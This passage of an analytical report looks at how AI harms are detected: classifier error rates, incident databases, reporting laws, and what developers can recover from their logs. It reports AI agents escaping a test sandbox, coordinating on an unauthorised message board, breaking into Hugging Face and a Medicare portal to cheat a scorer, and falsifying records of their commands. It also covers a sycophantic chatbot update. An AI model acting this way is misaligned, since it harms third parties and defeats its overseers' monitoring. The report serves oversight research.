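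A second scorer can raise the precision. Suppose a slower model rechecks every alarm and keeps 90 per cent of the correct ones and 1 per cent of the false ones. About 810 correct alarms and 1,000 false ones would remain, and the precision would rise to 45 per cent. This works only if the two models make different mistakes. If both mistake a scene in a thriller for a real threat, the false alarm will remain.

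Finding the harmful conversations that the classifier missed is harder. In this example it missed 100, or about one in every million unflagged conversations. Reviewers who read 100,000 unflagged conversations at random would probably find none. A developer can instead write harmful test conversations and see how many the classifier flags, but the result is less reliable the less the tests resemble what real users write.

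The same errors distort estimates of how common a harm is. Let p be the true share of conversations that are harmful, Se the classifier's sensitivity, and Sp its specificity, which is the share of harmless conversations that it correctly leaves unflagged. The flagged share, q, consists of correct alarms and false ones:

q = p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp)

Solving for p gives a correction:

p = (q + Sp − 1)/(Se + Sp − 1)

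In the example, the classifier flags 0.100899 per cent of conversations, which is about a hundred times the true prevalence. With a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.999, the correction recovers the right answer:

p = (0.00100899 + 0.999 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.999 − 1) = 0.00000899/0.899 = 0.00001

If the developer believes that the false-positive rate is 0.09 per cent when it is really 0.10, the formula gives a prevalence of about 12 in 100,000, twelve times the true figure. If the developer believes that the rate is 0.11 per cent, the formula gives about minus 10 in 100,000, which is impossible. To measure the false-positive rate to within 0.01 percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence, reviewers would have to check about 384,000 harmless conversations.

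Reviewing a sample of the alarms takes less work. If reviewers read 10,000 of them, they should find about 89 harmful conversations, give or take 18. The developer can then estimate the share of all conversations that are harmful by multiplying the flagged share by the precision and dividing by the sensitivity. If the sensitivity is known, the estimate should be within about 20 per cent of the truth. However, the reviewers must be extremely accurate. If they wrongly confirmed 1 per cent of the false alarms, they would count another 99 conversations as harmful and more than double the estimate.

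These calculations make OpenAI's smallest figures difficult to interpret. The company says it has to tolerate some false positives to catch enough real cases, and compares this to testing for a rare disease. But it doesn't publish the false-positive rate or say whether it corrected for it. If 0.01 per cent of messages show signs of psychosis or mania, a false-positive rate of 0.01 per cent would wrongly flag about as many messages as actually show those signs. Counting users instead of messages can magnify the error. Suppose each user sends 50 messages a week, and the classifier wrongly flags one message in 100,000. If a single flag is enough to count a user, about 0.05 per cent of users without symptoms would be counted each week, close to the 0.07 per cent that OpenAI reported.

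Trends can be more reliable than levels, because a constant false-positive rate cancels when analysts subtract one week's flagged share from another's. But the rate can change with the conversations. If more people begin to write thrillers and the false-positive rate rises from 0.100 to 0.105 per cent, the classifier will raise 5,000 additional alarms, five times the total number of harmful conversations. Developers also change their classifiers. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* says that ChatGPT had sometimes failed to block content because a classifier underestimated its severity, and that the company was adjusting the thresholds. The adjustment may well protect users, but an analyst who compared alarms before and after it could mistake its effect for a change in users' behaviour.

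### What logs leave out

Logs usually don't record harm that happens after the conversation ends, such as an overdose by someone who followed bad advice. A user's purpose is also hard to judge from text. A nurse and a person planning suicide could ask the same question about a lethal dose. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio can't reliably identify a user's intent.

Some harms fall on people who never used the system. If a scammer asks a chatbot to write a friendly email from a bank, the log shows a polite message and a satisfied user, but not the person who loses her savings to the fraud. If the scammer divides the work among several companies' chatbots, each developer sees only part of the plan.

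A classifier can only detect categories that someone has defined. OpenAI, for example, added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests in October 2025, nearly three years after it released ChatGPT. Clio can reveal a problem that nobody has defined, but only if the problem appears in many conversations. Tamkin and colleagues say it is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse and can't prove that a harm is absent. A capable model may also behave in ways that evade a monitor.

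Many conversations never reach the developer. Anyone can download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public, and run it on their own computer. The developer then has no log of these conversations and usually can't tell how many people are using the model or for what.

Even where logs exist, privacy limits what a company can do with them. Tamkin and colleagues left business customers out of their published results, and Anthropic excludes some organisations from Clio because it has agreed not to retain their data. The results therefore cannot show how the use of Claude through those accounts affects people at work. Clio also does not support analysis by location, so Anthropic's staff cannot use it to discover that a harm is concentrated in one town.

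## Reporting systems for AI incidents

Developers can rarely tell from their logs what happened after a conversation ended, so someone else has to record the harm, and for most AI systems journalists have done this.

### Databases built from news stories

A non-profit organisation runs the AI Incident Database, which collects accounts of harm from the public. Anyone can submit one, usually as a link to a news article, and editors group the articles about each event into a single incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes the database's scope as any "alleged harm or near harm event" to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. By October 2025 the database held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports about them.

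The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a similar monitor that needs less human work. Software searches the news, and a machine-learning model picks out the relevant stories. The OECD counts an event as an incident only if harm has occurred, such as an injury, a violation of rights or damage to property. It lists potential harms separately as hazards.

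A harm reaches either collection only if a journalist hears about it and an editor considers it worth publishing. Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 people the same wrong advice about a tax allowance, and each loses £50. The total loss is £500,000, but no single case is newsworthy, and most victims will never find out. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that news-based databases contain too many sudden, dramatic events reported in English and too few slow or widely spread harms.

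Some researchers classify the entries by cause, such as biased training data or deliberate misuse, and others by the kind of harm, such as injury or financial loss. The AI Incident Database hosts several of these schemes because reasonable people may classify the same event differently. Its editors have not applied any of them to every entry, but outside researchers have used a language model to label the whole collection.

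Even counting the entries is difficult, because some describe a single case and others cover many people. Mengesha and colleagues searched the database for cases in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, and found 2 entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Both 2024 entries concerned one person's suicide. The 2025 entries included six individual cases, three safety tests and three broader accounts, one of them based on OpenAI's own figures for its users. The researchers' software estimated that the 12 entries together represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harms. The sixfold rise in entries is therefore almost no help in judging how much the harm itself grew.

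Readers can easily mistake such a collection for a survey. In early 2026 the database's blog stated that fraud using deepfakes (realistic fake recordings or images) was "now a default business model". Four days later The Guardian reported that a "study" had found such fraud on an industrial scale. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), one of whom founded the database, recount this as a warning in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*.

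### Testing the database against collision reports

Abraham and colleagues looked for a type of AI whose harms somebody counts independently, and chose self-driving cars. Companies that test them in California must report every collision to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within ten days. They must also report how many miles their cars drive, and the state can penalise companies that don't comply.

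The researchers took 75 autonomous vehicle incidents from the AI Incident Database, covering July 2014 to February 2025, and compared the monthly counts with collisions recorded by the DMV from 2019 onwards. The database recorded 0 to 4 incidents a month, and the DMV recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation was 0.123, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Because news stories can appear long after a crash, the researchers also shifted one series by up to six months in either direction. The highest correlation, at a delay of two months, was 0.199, which could still be due to chance.

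They then sorted the months into six phases, borrowed from the way public-health agencies describe epidemics:

- no recorded incidents
- rare incidents
- rapid expansion
- persistent incidents that nobody has brought under control
- persistent incidents that safeguards have reduced
- rare incidents that safeguards have kept rare

A simple rule assigned each month to a phase according to its number of incidents and the recent trend. The database and the DMV data gave the same phase in 15.3 per cent of months. Chance alone would have produced agreement in 9.7 per cent. Cohen's kappa expresses the improvement over chance as a share of the largest improvement possible:

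κ = (0.153 − 0.097)/(1 − 0.097) ≈ 0.062

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. The phase that the database suggested was almost useless for predicting the phase in the DMV data.

Abraham and colleagues give the shared period as January 2019 to February 2025, which is 74 months, but say that it contains 85. Their percentages fit 85, because 13 months out of 85 is 15.3 per cent and no whole number of months out of 74 gives that figure. They also place October 2023 at position 57 in the DMV series, which suggests that the series did begin in January 2019. In that case, 85 months would run to January 2026, 11 months past the end of their database sample. If they treated those 11 months as free of incidents, they made the database look slightly worse than it was. Leaving them out would raise agreement to 13 months in 74, or 18 per cent, which is still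 poor.

Much of the disagreement was unavoidable because the database had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, while the DMV recorded at least one collision every month. The phases matched in a third of the other 39 months. The rule is also fragile when a month has so few incidents. A small change in one cut-off moves 26 of the database's 128 months between the controlled and uncontrolled phases. The published totals also fit a different cut-off from the one the paper states.

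The two sources also count different kinds of event. The DMV counts every collision, however minor, involving a test car in California. The 75 database incidents come from several places and include some that aren't collisions, such as complaints about how Tesla advertised its driver-assistance software and a case in which the navigation app Waze directed drivers towards wildfires. The low correlation therefore shows that the monthly number of entries isn't a reliable measure of whether collisions are rising or falling, but it doesn't show that the database misses serious crashes.

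Publicity can even make the two sources move in opposite directions. In October 2023 a car run by the company Cruise struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise suspended its operations, and its collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. But the average number of incidents in the database was higher in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before. The difference was small enough to be due to chance, but Abraham and colleagues attribute it to press coverage. If they are right, it is an example of stimulated reporting.

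### What the miles changed

Between December 2020 and November 2024, the DMV recorded 23.4 million miles driven by self-driving cars, and the database gained 39 incidents, or 1.67 per million miles. The monthly number of incidents was almost flat, but the number per million miles fell by about 0.023 each month. Someone who saw only the incident counts might therefore miss a possible improvement in safety.

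The evidence for an improvement is weak, however. If the true rate had not changed, a trend at least this steep in either direction would appear about 27 per cent of the time (p = 0.274). Abraham and colleagues go too far in saying that the growth in driving, rather than rising risk, accounts for the incidents. The rate also divides incidents from several places by miles driven only in California. The mileage comes from testing reports, so it may leave out miles driven by cars carrying paying passengers.

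Mileage was available for only four years, so the researchers classified the phases by counts instead of rates. A month could therefore move into a worse phase because more cars were on the road. The researchers acknowledge that a proper classification needs a rate. Even the DMV phases, their standard of comparison, therefore don't measure how dangerous each mile was.

Abraham and colleagues conclude that experts, rather than a formula, should interpret the entries. To show how, they read the database articles without using the DMV data and picked out three turning points: the first incident involving Waymo, another self-driving company, in 2016, the expansion of Cruise in 2022 and its suspension in 2023. The last two roughly match the period when the DMV recorded the most collisions. This is a weak test, because the researchers had already analysed the DMV data. They also assumed that companies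 rarely make their cars less safe, and that the number of incidents therefore depends mainly on the miles driven. An expert who makes that assumption can't discover that a software update has made the cars more dangerous.

For deepfakes, no one collects a figure comparable to miles driven. The researchers instead used the number of "stars", a kind of bookmark, that programmers had given eight deepfake tools on the code-sharing site GitHub. After adjusting 296 incidents for this measure and for internet searches, they dated a lasting rise in risk to March 2022, about a year before the number of incidents surged. They link the rise to the release of two face-swapping programs, Roop and FaceFusion, but both came out in 2023. Stars are a far less reliable denominator than miles driven, because they reflect how many programmers noticed a tool, and one criminal with a single copy can make thousands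 of fakes.

### Reports on medical devices that use AI

Manufacturers and hospitals are legally required to report to MAUDE, the FDA's device database, so it does not depend on journalists. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, a peer-reviewed study in npj Digital Medicine, Boris Babic and colleagues (2025) looked at 823 AI devices that the FDA had cleared between 2010 and 2023 and found 943 reports about them in MAUDE. A few products accounted for nearly all of the reports, so most of the devices had none. These figures can't show whether the devices without reports were safe, rarely used, or had problems that nobody reported.

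A report in MAUDE classifies an event as a death, an injury or a malfunction. This works well for a pump that stops or a wire that breaks, but badly for software whose errors are spread thinly over many patients. Suppose a program that looks for tumours on scans misses 10 per cent of them when hospitals install it, and 12 per cent after they replace their scanners. If 200 hospitals together scan 5,000 patients with a tumour each year, the program now misses 600 instead of 500, an average of one additional missed tumour per hospital every two years.

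No radiologist would notice such a change. If she investigated one missed tumour, the chance that the new scanners were responsible would be only one in six, since 100 of the 600 misses are additional. She would also have no obvious malfunction to report, because the program was never expected to find every tumour. The harm is a higher error rate, which a form about one patient has no field to record. Babic and colleagues conclude that the present system is inadequate for judging the safety of these devices, partly because it was not built to detect the effects of changes in patients or conditions.

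The label "AI-enabled" can also mislead, because a report about an AI-enabled device may concern a fault unrelated to its AI program, such as a broken motor in a scanner. Someone has to read the written account to find out which part failed, and the person who wrote it may not have known.

### What the law requires

Lawmakers have begun to require reports from AI companies directly. The table gives the main duties as they stood in October 2026.

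| Law | Who must report | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of the most powerful ("frontier") models | Death or injury caused by loss of control of a model or by tampering with or theft of its trained parameters; catastrophic harm; some kinds of deception by a model | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority in urgent cases |
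| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Developers of frontier models | The same events as in California | 72 hours | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest | National market-surveillance authorities |
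| EU AI Act, Article 55, with its code of practice | Providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" | The same harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

The first of the two European duties has little practical effect yet because the EU has postponed its rules for "high-risk" systems, which include those that help select job applicants or decide who receives state benefits. The rules were due to apply from August 2026 but will now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws already cover, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duty for general-purpose models has applied since August 2025. Signing the code of practice,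 which sets the deadlines in the last row, is voluntary, but companies that do not sign must still report serious incidents "without undue delay".

The American laws cover very little of the harm people experience. Under California's SB 53, a catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's computers and hurt nobody, the incident would probably not have to be reported, unless the damage was enormous or the agent had deceived its developer in a way that materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. The deception criterion is unusual because it does not require any harm. Sidhu and colleagues point out that New York proposed a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, before it adopted California's definition.

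Suppose a man asks a chatbot how much of a medicine to take, follows its advice and dies. California and New York would not require a report, since one death from bad advice is neither a catastrophe nor a loss of control. Article 73 would not normally apply either, because a general-purpose chatbot isn't usually a high-risk system. Under the EU's code, a company whose model poses systemic risk would have ten days to report the death if it learned of it and had reason to think the chatbot had contributed. If the man's family blamed a pharmacist's error, the company might never hear about the death.

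Outside researchers will see little of what companies file. Mengesha and colleagues note that neither American law requires the reports to be public, and that reports in Europe go to different authorities, which have no duty to combine or publish them. From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary each year. Withholding the reports may protect trade secrets and details that could help an attacker, but it also prevents the kind of independent checking researchers do with FAERS and VAERS.

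Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction with a general AI law that required incident reports as of May 2026. Rules for particular products, such as California's for self-driving cars, can be much stricter and have produced better data.

Reporting forms also differ in the information they request. The European Commission's draft form for high-risk systems asks for the product's registration number and software version, which could help investigators much as a vaccine's lot number does. The OECD's proposed form asks more about how people were using the system and whether several systems were involved. The Commission lets companies send a first account quickly and explain the cause later, which seems sensible because few will understand a failure within two days.

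### Proposals for a wider system

Some researchers want governments to build something closer to FAERS. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues argue that regulators know much less than companies about what goes wrong after an AI system's release, and that testing beforehand cannot reveal every problem. They reviewed 21 studies of American reporting systems and compared 11 systems in health, transport and digital security. They recommend requiring developers to report a short list of severe events, and accepting voluntary reports of anything else from users and from businesses that build on a model.

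Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, commissioned the report in September 2024, when he vetoed an AI safety bill. Both groups want to begin with a narrow list, because trivial reports can overwhelm agencies, and to widen it as they learn. They would also send reports to agencies that already have relevant powers. For example, the FDA would remain responsible for a faulty AI device.

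Starting narrow could make it harder to discover harms that nobody predicted, which is another of their aims, depending on how lawmakers narrow the list. Under FAERS, companies must report serious events that are missing from a drug's label, whatever the mechanism, so a company could report liver failure without having foreseen it. A rule that covered every death or serious injury in which an AI system might have played a part would also select incidents by their severity. SB 53 instead specifies several of the mechanisms, such as loss of control and stolen parameters, so it is less likely to reveal a new one.

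Companies may also stay silent because a report could lead to a lawsuit, an investigation or a fall in the share price. Gailmard and colleagues propose a "safe harbour", under which regulators would not punish a company that reported promptly and honestly, unless it had been wilfully negligent. They base this on the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the US aviation regulator. Pilots can confidentially report their own mistakes and near misses, and in return the regulator generally does not suspend their licences over what they report.

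The comparison with aviation is limited because a pilot who reports a near miss has usually hurt nobody, whereas an AI company that reports a death may owe the family compensation. If the safe harbour also blocked private lawsuits, it would deprive victims of compensation for the sake of better data. Lawmakers could instead bar courts from using the report itself as evidence, while leaving the family free to sue over the death.

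Individual employees and outside researchers need a different kind of protection. SB 53 bars employers from retaliating against certain employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks. Outside researchers have less protection. Bommasani and colleagues describe how companies' terms of service often prohibit independent safety testing, so a researcher who finds a dangerous flaw can lose her account or face legal action. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates asked for a safe harbour for such testing.

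The strongest evidence that human reports would add to automated monitoring comes from technical failures. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people reported 38.3 per cent of incidents and automated monitors found the rest. Those incidents were problems such as outages, which engineers and customers could see, so the share may be quite different for harm to someone's health or finances.

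### Objections

The definitions leave much to the reporter's judgment. Under the EU's law, a serious incident is one in which an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to harm. Suppose a chatbot reassures a woman that her chest pain is indigestion, and she waits a day before calling a doctor and dies. The chatbot may have indirectly led to her death, or she might have waited anyway. Sidhu and colleagues list other unsettled questions, such as whether near misses should count and whether a fault that affects 1,000 people is one incident or 1,000. Two companies could answer these questions differently in good faith, so the one with more reports might just be more careful about reporting.

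AI regulators could ask for reports of suspected harms, as drug regulators do, but they would then receive more reports of coincidences. If a chatbot has hundreds of millions of users, many of them will die in any given week, and some of those will have asked it about their health.

Gailmard and colleagues accept that reports cannot show the size of a risk without usage figures, such as how many people use a model or how often they ask a certain kind of question. None of the duties in the table would supply those figures, because each applies only when something has gone wrong. Bommasani and colleagues count this among the advantages of reporting, since a company has nothing to file until an incident occurs. But California learned how many collisions its self-driving cars had per mile only because companies must report their mileage whether or not their cars crash. An AI developer could easily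 count conversations, but it might resist publishing the number, and a conversation is a cruder measure of use than a mile.

Reporting may also cost more than its supporters suggest. Bommasani and colleagues describe it as cheap compared with other kinds of regulation, but they cite an estimate that the US cybersecurity agency's mandatory reporting will cost billions of dollars over ten years, though they expect the benefits to be larger. Much of the cost comes from investigating the reports, and a government that spent too little on investigators would be left with many unverified claims.

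Gailmard and colleagues use two active surveillance systems as precedents for a reporting system. They list the Vaccine Safety Datalink among their 11 systems and describe participation in it as voluntary, and they cite the FDA's Sentinel as an example of starting with narrow criteria. Any success these two systems have had supports active surveillance rather than a reporting system.

The hardest objection to answer is that some people harmed by AI don't know it was involved. A patient who suspects a tablet knows that she swallowed it, but a man whose insurer refuses to pay for an operation may not know that software recommended the refusal. A woman who sends money to a caller with her son's voice may never learn that a program imitated it. In the earlier formula for the sensitivity of reporting, the chance that someone attributes the harm to the product is close to zero in such cases, so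 better forms, legal protection and training would barely increase reports.

Gailmard and colleagues recognise that reporting works only if the reporter can identify an event, and suggest clear criteria and lighter duties for people with less technical knowledge. These measures would help a hospital that knows it uses an AI system, but not the man with the insurer, who would first need to be told that software had played a part in the decision. Utah already requires some chatbots to identify themselves as artificial, and a similar rule for automated decisions would give him a reason to suspect the software. Such a rule would not help the woman whose caller was a criminal, because the caller would not comply.

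## AI harms noticed by those affected and harms found in logs

A developer can hold a detailed record of a harm and still recognise it later than the people affected. This happened with a flattering version of ChatGPT in 2025 and with a break-in by AI agents in 2026. The companies involved in each case have published enough to compare what outsiders noticed with what the developer's data showed.

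### The flattering version of GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

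OpenAI's offline tests of the update, which put fixed sets of questions to the model, generally looked good. So did an A/B test, in which the company gave the new version to a small number of users and tracked their ratings, preferences between answers and usage. Some expert testers who talked to the model thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because the users in the trial had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

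OpenAI's pre-release tests did not measure sycophancy, although some of its researchers were studying related problems. Users' ratings could not make up for this, because people often like being agreed with. The update also added training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thinks helped weaken the training signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Users' liking for agreement could therefore make the model more flattering and also improve its results in the A/B test.

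Average ratings can also hide a serious harm that affects few conversations. Suppose users approve of 70 per cent of the old version's answers and 72 per cent of the new version's, but one in 1,000 of the new version's answers encourages a dangerous decision. Even if users disliked every such answer, the new version's approval would fall only to 71.9 per cent, still higher than the old version's.

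Users complained soon after the release. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that one user who pretended to have an eating disorder received a reply that celebrated hunger. OpenAI monitored usage and feedback for two days and had concluded by Sunday 27 April that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began to restore the previous version on Monday, a process that took about a day.

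OpenAI mentions user feedback as one of several signals, so it may not fully explain the quick response. But users were in a good position to notice the change because many had used the previous version earlier that week and could compare the two, much as an analyst compares the same patients before and after they start a drug. A slower harm, such as growing reliance on the chatbot for company, would be harder to trace to one update. It would be harder still if users didn't know the model had changed, and OpenAI had not announced this update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle.

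After the rollback, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process, so it could check later models for a problem that people had first noticed themselves. It also committed to blocking a release over problems such as deception or unreliability, even when A/B tests looked good. It promised to give more weight to testers' impressions and to announce even small updates. For some releases, it planned to let volunteers try the model early and give direct feedback.

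### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. It ran the models as agents, which can take actions on a computer as well as write answers, and intended to isolate them from the internet and from one another. The agents escaped, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

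Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did, but it did so by searching its own logs. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, says the company detected the intrusion earlier that week, so probably two to four days after it began. A language model that sorts the company's security data helped pick out the signals that together revealed the break-in. Staff then used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, and in hours they reconstructed a sequence that would usually have taken days. They first tried commercial models, but the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the work, so they switched to an open-weight model on the company's own computers.

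Hugging Face's records showed that an autonomous system had carried out the attack, but not who was running it or which model it used. The company reported the break-in to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

OpenAI had seen signs of trouble much earlier. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report that OpenAI published with it give these dates:

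- **12 May:** During training, an agent left a message for other agents in a shared software library. Others did the same, and the library became an unauthorised message board.
- **Late May:** An OpenAI team saw an agent using the board and noticed that agents had reached the internet without permission.
- **27 June:** A security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and saw that agents were using a message board, but the staff on call advised that the test did not have to stop.
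- **4–5 July:** The agents' activity knocked out the shared library. Security staff opened an incident and rebuilt the library, which erased the board. The leaders responsible for the response did not know about the board or understand how much the agents were communicating.
- **7–8 July:** OpenAI resumed its hacking tests, and within about a day agents had set up a new board.
- **17 July:** After reading Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer, to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.
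- **19 July:** A security tool raised an alert about unusual activity on OpenAI's own network.
- **20 July:** OpenAI connected its agents to the attack and told Hugging Face. It told the public the next day.

Agents had set off the alert on 19 July by attacking OpenAI's own systems, which played no part in the earlier break-in at Hugging Face. While investigating, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face login credentials among files that the agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials during its own response, and that the address of an OpenAI system appeared in its records.

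OpenAI discovered its part in the attack nine days after the break-in began and about eight weeks after its staff had first seen the board. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have taken much longer to discover this, though Hugging Face might still have traced the attack because it had the address.

OpenAI already had software that checks agents' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but was not running it on these tests. The company says the current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to get better at finding this kind of behaviour, so the result may partly reflect hindsight. OpenAI also does not report how often the software raises false alarms.

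An earlier alert might not have prevented the attack. On 27 June responders received an alert, understood much of its cause and let the test continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports several warning signs that OpenAI missed or did not act on. The company now expects responders to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

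The earlier formula for the sensitivity of spontaneous reporting has a counterpart for logs:

sensitivity = P(recorded) × P(scanned) × P(flagged) × P(acted on)

Suppose a developer's logs record 95 per cent of harms, its monitors scan 60 per cent of those and flag 80 per cent of what they scan, and staff act on half of the flags. The developer then acts on about 23 per cent of harms (0.95 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.228). Flagging every scanned harm would raise this only to about 29 per cent. Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI failed mainly at scanning what it had logged and at acting on flags.

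### What the logs later showed

Once investigators knew what to look for, they could reconstruct the attack in great detail from the logs. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what they learned during six days at OpenAI in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the second board, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents’ actions and written reasoning.

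About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators counted messages by the hour and found a peak on 11 July, when about 60 per cent of the board's traffic concerned Hugging Face. They also traced how work passed between agents. Of 30 agents chosen at random, 9 had received tasks that originated with one particular agent, but because the sample was small, the true share could be anywhere from about 15 to 50 per cent. Some agents wrote that the attack was outside their assigned task and then took part anyway.

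The transcripts also helped to explain why the agents attacked. In a later timeline quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), Hugging Face inferred that the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions to the test, which the company might host. Wijk and colleagues agree that the agents were trying to cheat, but conclude that they were mostly looking for information about how the test was scored. The agents had already worked out the expected answers, but wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. Hugging Face would have struggled to learn this from its own records, which did not include the agents' reasoning.

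OpenAI also searched its logs for causes. The 898 ExploitGym tasks included 198 (22 per cent) that no model had ever solved, yet these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI could make this comparison because it knew the denominator, the number of tasks of each kind it had set. It also found that serious forms of unauthorised communication had become more common during one of the training runs that produced the main model behind the attack. Its records contained evidence of this trend before the July tests, but OpenAI measured it only afterwards.

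The outside investigators' data left out a small fraction of the agents' communication and activity, and there was so much text that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI set the scope of the investigation. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period under review as 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues say that the period officially began on 26 June, but that nearly all the transcripts they read dated from 7 July or later. They did not examine the earlier incidents in training or how OpenAI had handled its investigation, so the account of what its staff noticed in May and June comes from OpenAI alone.

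The transcripts were not entirely reliable either. In about 7 per cent of those that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, an agent had at some point made it look as if it had run a different command from the one it ran, though always on a small scale. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate these records affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different records or different attempts. Surveillance of health records does not have this problem, because a drug cannot alter a patient's file. With AI agents, the risk of altered records is a reason to compare a developer's logs with records held elsewhere, as OpenAI and Hugging Face did when they matched the stolen credentials.

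### Longer delays and what they can show

Two other incidents took longer to become known. In August 2026 OpenAI discovered that its agents had accessed an Australian Medicare portal in June, one to three months earlier. It notified the Australian government on 10 September, between ten days and six weeks after the discovery. A legal deadline that starts when a company learns of an incident could have shortened the delay in notifying the government, but not the time OpenAI took to discover the access.

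In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. The earliest of these events was at least two months old by then.

| Case | When it began | Who noticed, and when | Time until the developer knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | 24 April 2025 | Testers had doubts before the release, and users complained soon after it | About three days |
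| Attack on Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 | Hugging Face, from its own logs, by 16 July | Nine days |
| Medicare portal | June 2026 | OpenAI, in August | One to three months |
| Anthropic's evaluations | April 2026 | Anthropic, by July | Four months at most |

The last two cases can't show whether developers or the people affected notice harm sooner, because the dates don't show whether the Australian agency or the three organisations had already noticed anything. If they had, the developers were slower than the people affected, as in the first two cases. Otherwise, the developers found intrusions that the victims had missed.

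The four cases also cannot show how often either route succeeds, because an intrusion that neither the developer nor the victim detected would not be in the table. Their delays are also likely to be shorter than those of a typical incident. Suppose incidents happen at a steady rate, and developers discover half of them after one month and the other half after a year. After the first six months, a reviewer would see only the quick discoveries and calculate an average delay of one month, but the true average is six and a half months. Epidemiologists call this right truncation, and it is strongest when the incidents are recent, as three of these four are.

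## Designing AI oversight that uses both

A developer that collects reports and also searches its logs can compare the two lists of incidents and use the overlap to estimate roughly how many incidents both methods missed. Sidhu and colleagues checked the published safety policies of 11 AI developers and found that only five explicitly described both a channel for reporting problems and monitoring of the models' outputs. The other six may do more than they publish.

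### Estimating what both lists missed

Suppose people report 60 incidents in a year, monitoring finds 200, and 20 are on both lists. Monitoring therefore caught 20 of the 60 reported incidents, or a third. If it also caught a third of all incidents, there were about 600. This is the reasoning behind capture–recapture, which ecologists use to count fish by marking some, releasing them and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. The simple calculation tends to run too high when the overlap is small, so statisticians often use Douglas Chapman's version, where n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the lists and m is the overlap:

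N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1 = (61 × 201)/21 − 1 ≈ 583

The two lists contain 240 different incidents, so about 343 are on neither. Only 20 incidents are on both lists, so the total could plausibly be anywhere from about 400 to 770.

The formula assumes that a reported incident is no more likely than any other to be flagged. If people and monitors both tend to notice the same conspicuous harms, the estimate will be too low. In this invented example, the lists have the same lengths and the same overlap as before, but there are really 900 incidents:

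| | Conspicuous harms | Subtle harms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 100 | 800 | 900 |
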